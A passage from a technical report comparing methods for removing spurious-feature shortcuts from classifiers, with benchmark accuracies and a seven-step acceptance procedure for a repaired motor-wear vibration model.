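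- Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the highest error.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction, so it is the closest relative of RioT.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) generates altered pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher then picks out those whose true class did not change, and these join the training data.

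The table shows accuracy in per cent. Methods that need labels for the spurious feature were given the correct ones. The averages over all nine dataset versions were calculated for this report. The tissue column is for the version in which only one combination was rare.

| Method | Average of nine versions | Watermark on faces, two rare combinations | Hospital colour in tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
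| No repair | 64.7 | 51.3 | 75.4 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 57.5 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 56.3 | 81.0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 65.9 | 81.5 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 68.7 | 75.1 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 79.6 | 75.4 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine versions, but it had the advantage of a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert who makes few mistakes. Bender also helped develop CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses data that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training pictures. The network already classified most of these perfectly, so there was little left to correct.

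The ranking also changed with the data. On the tissue images, CFKD made no difference, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. RR-ClArC was very sensitive to its settings and to wrong labels. Its accuracy fell from 68.7 to 57.0 per cent when SpRAy supplied the labels for the watermark on faces.

Settings were hard to choose because, in eight of the nine versions, the validation data had only two pictures of each rare combination. Classifying one of these pictures correctly or incorrectly can change the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, so a setting can look excellent by luck. On one version of a hair-colour task, P-ClArC performed best on the validation data with an edit after the first layer, but best on the test data with an edit after the sixth.

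The problem of scarce validation data applies equally to time series, because it depends on the number of examples rather than the type of data. The ranking of the methods may not carry over, because Delzer and Bender used one network architecture, two-class tasks and one spurious feature at a time. For motors, CFKD would need a generator of realistic vibration signals and an expert who can tell whether an altered signal still comes from a worn motor, a judgement much harder than recognising a smile in a picture.

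Pahde and colleagues applied the ClArC methods to three kinds of medical images and to heart traces, and report that this reduced the models' use of the artefacts. In the heart traces, the artefact was static noise that they had added to the first second of one channel for patients with an enlarged heart chamber. Because its position was fixed, this artefact is much simpler than an echo or a production speed.

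### An acceptance procedure after repair

The overall accuracy is a poor test of a repair. Suppose 95 per cent of worn motors and 5 per cent of healthy ones have hum, and the unrepaired model has these accuracies:

| | With hum | Without hum |
|---|---|---|
| Worn | 99% | 60% |
| Healthy | 55% | 98% |

With equal numbers of worn and healthy motors, overall accuracy is 96 per cent, but accuracy is 78 per cent on average across the groups and 55 per cent for the worst group. The engineer should set limits for these figures, and for the tests below, before starting the repair.

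1. **Set aside test recordings for all four groups.** Neither training nor the choice of settings may use them, and they should come from other motors. With 140 independent recordings in a group, a measured accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of about 5 points either way. With two recordings, it means almost nothing.
2. **Measure each group at the threshold used in the plant.** The worst group has to pass, as well as the average. If nobody can record one of the groups, the engineer can add recorded hum to clean recordings, but should report that result separately.
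3. **Repeat the paired test.** The difference from the control model should be close to zero in both classes and at several levels of hum. The engineer should also count how many decisions change, because increases and decreases can cancel out in an average.
4. **Check that the model still detects wear.** On recordings without hum, it should do about as well as the control, including on early wear, where the signs are faint. If it ignores the hum but misses more worn motors, the repair has removed real signal.
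5. **Look for a replacement shortcut.** The engineer should repeat the background check and the searches for unknown artefacts on the repaired model, and compare its training accuracy with that of the control. An unexpectedly high training accuracy is a reason to look for a second artefact.
6. **Train the model several times.** On the press data, accuracy without the penalty varied widely from run to run, so one good result may be luck. The engineer should report the spread and the worst run, and then put the exact model that will go into use through the same tests.
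7. **Test at a new site before relying on the model.** A bench, microphone or factory that played no part in the repair can expose artefacts that all the earlier recordings share.

If the model fails the third test, a stronger penalty may help. If it then fails the fourth test, the penalty probably can't separate hum from wear in these data, and the engineer needs recordings of worn motors on a quiet bench.
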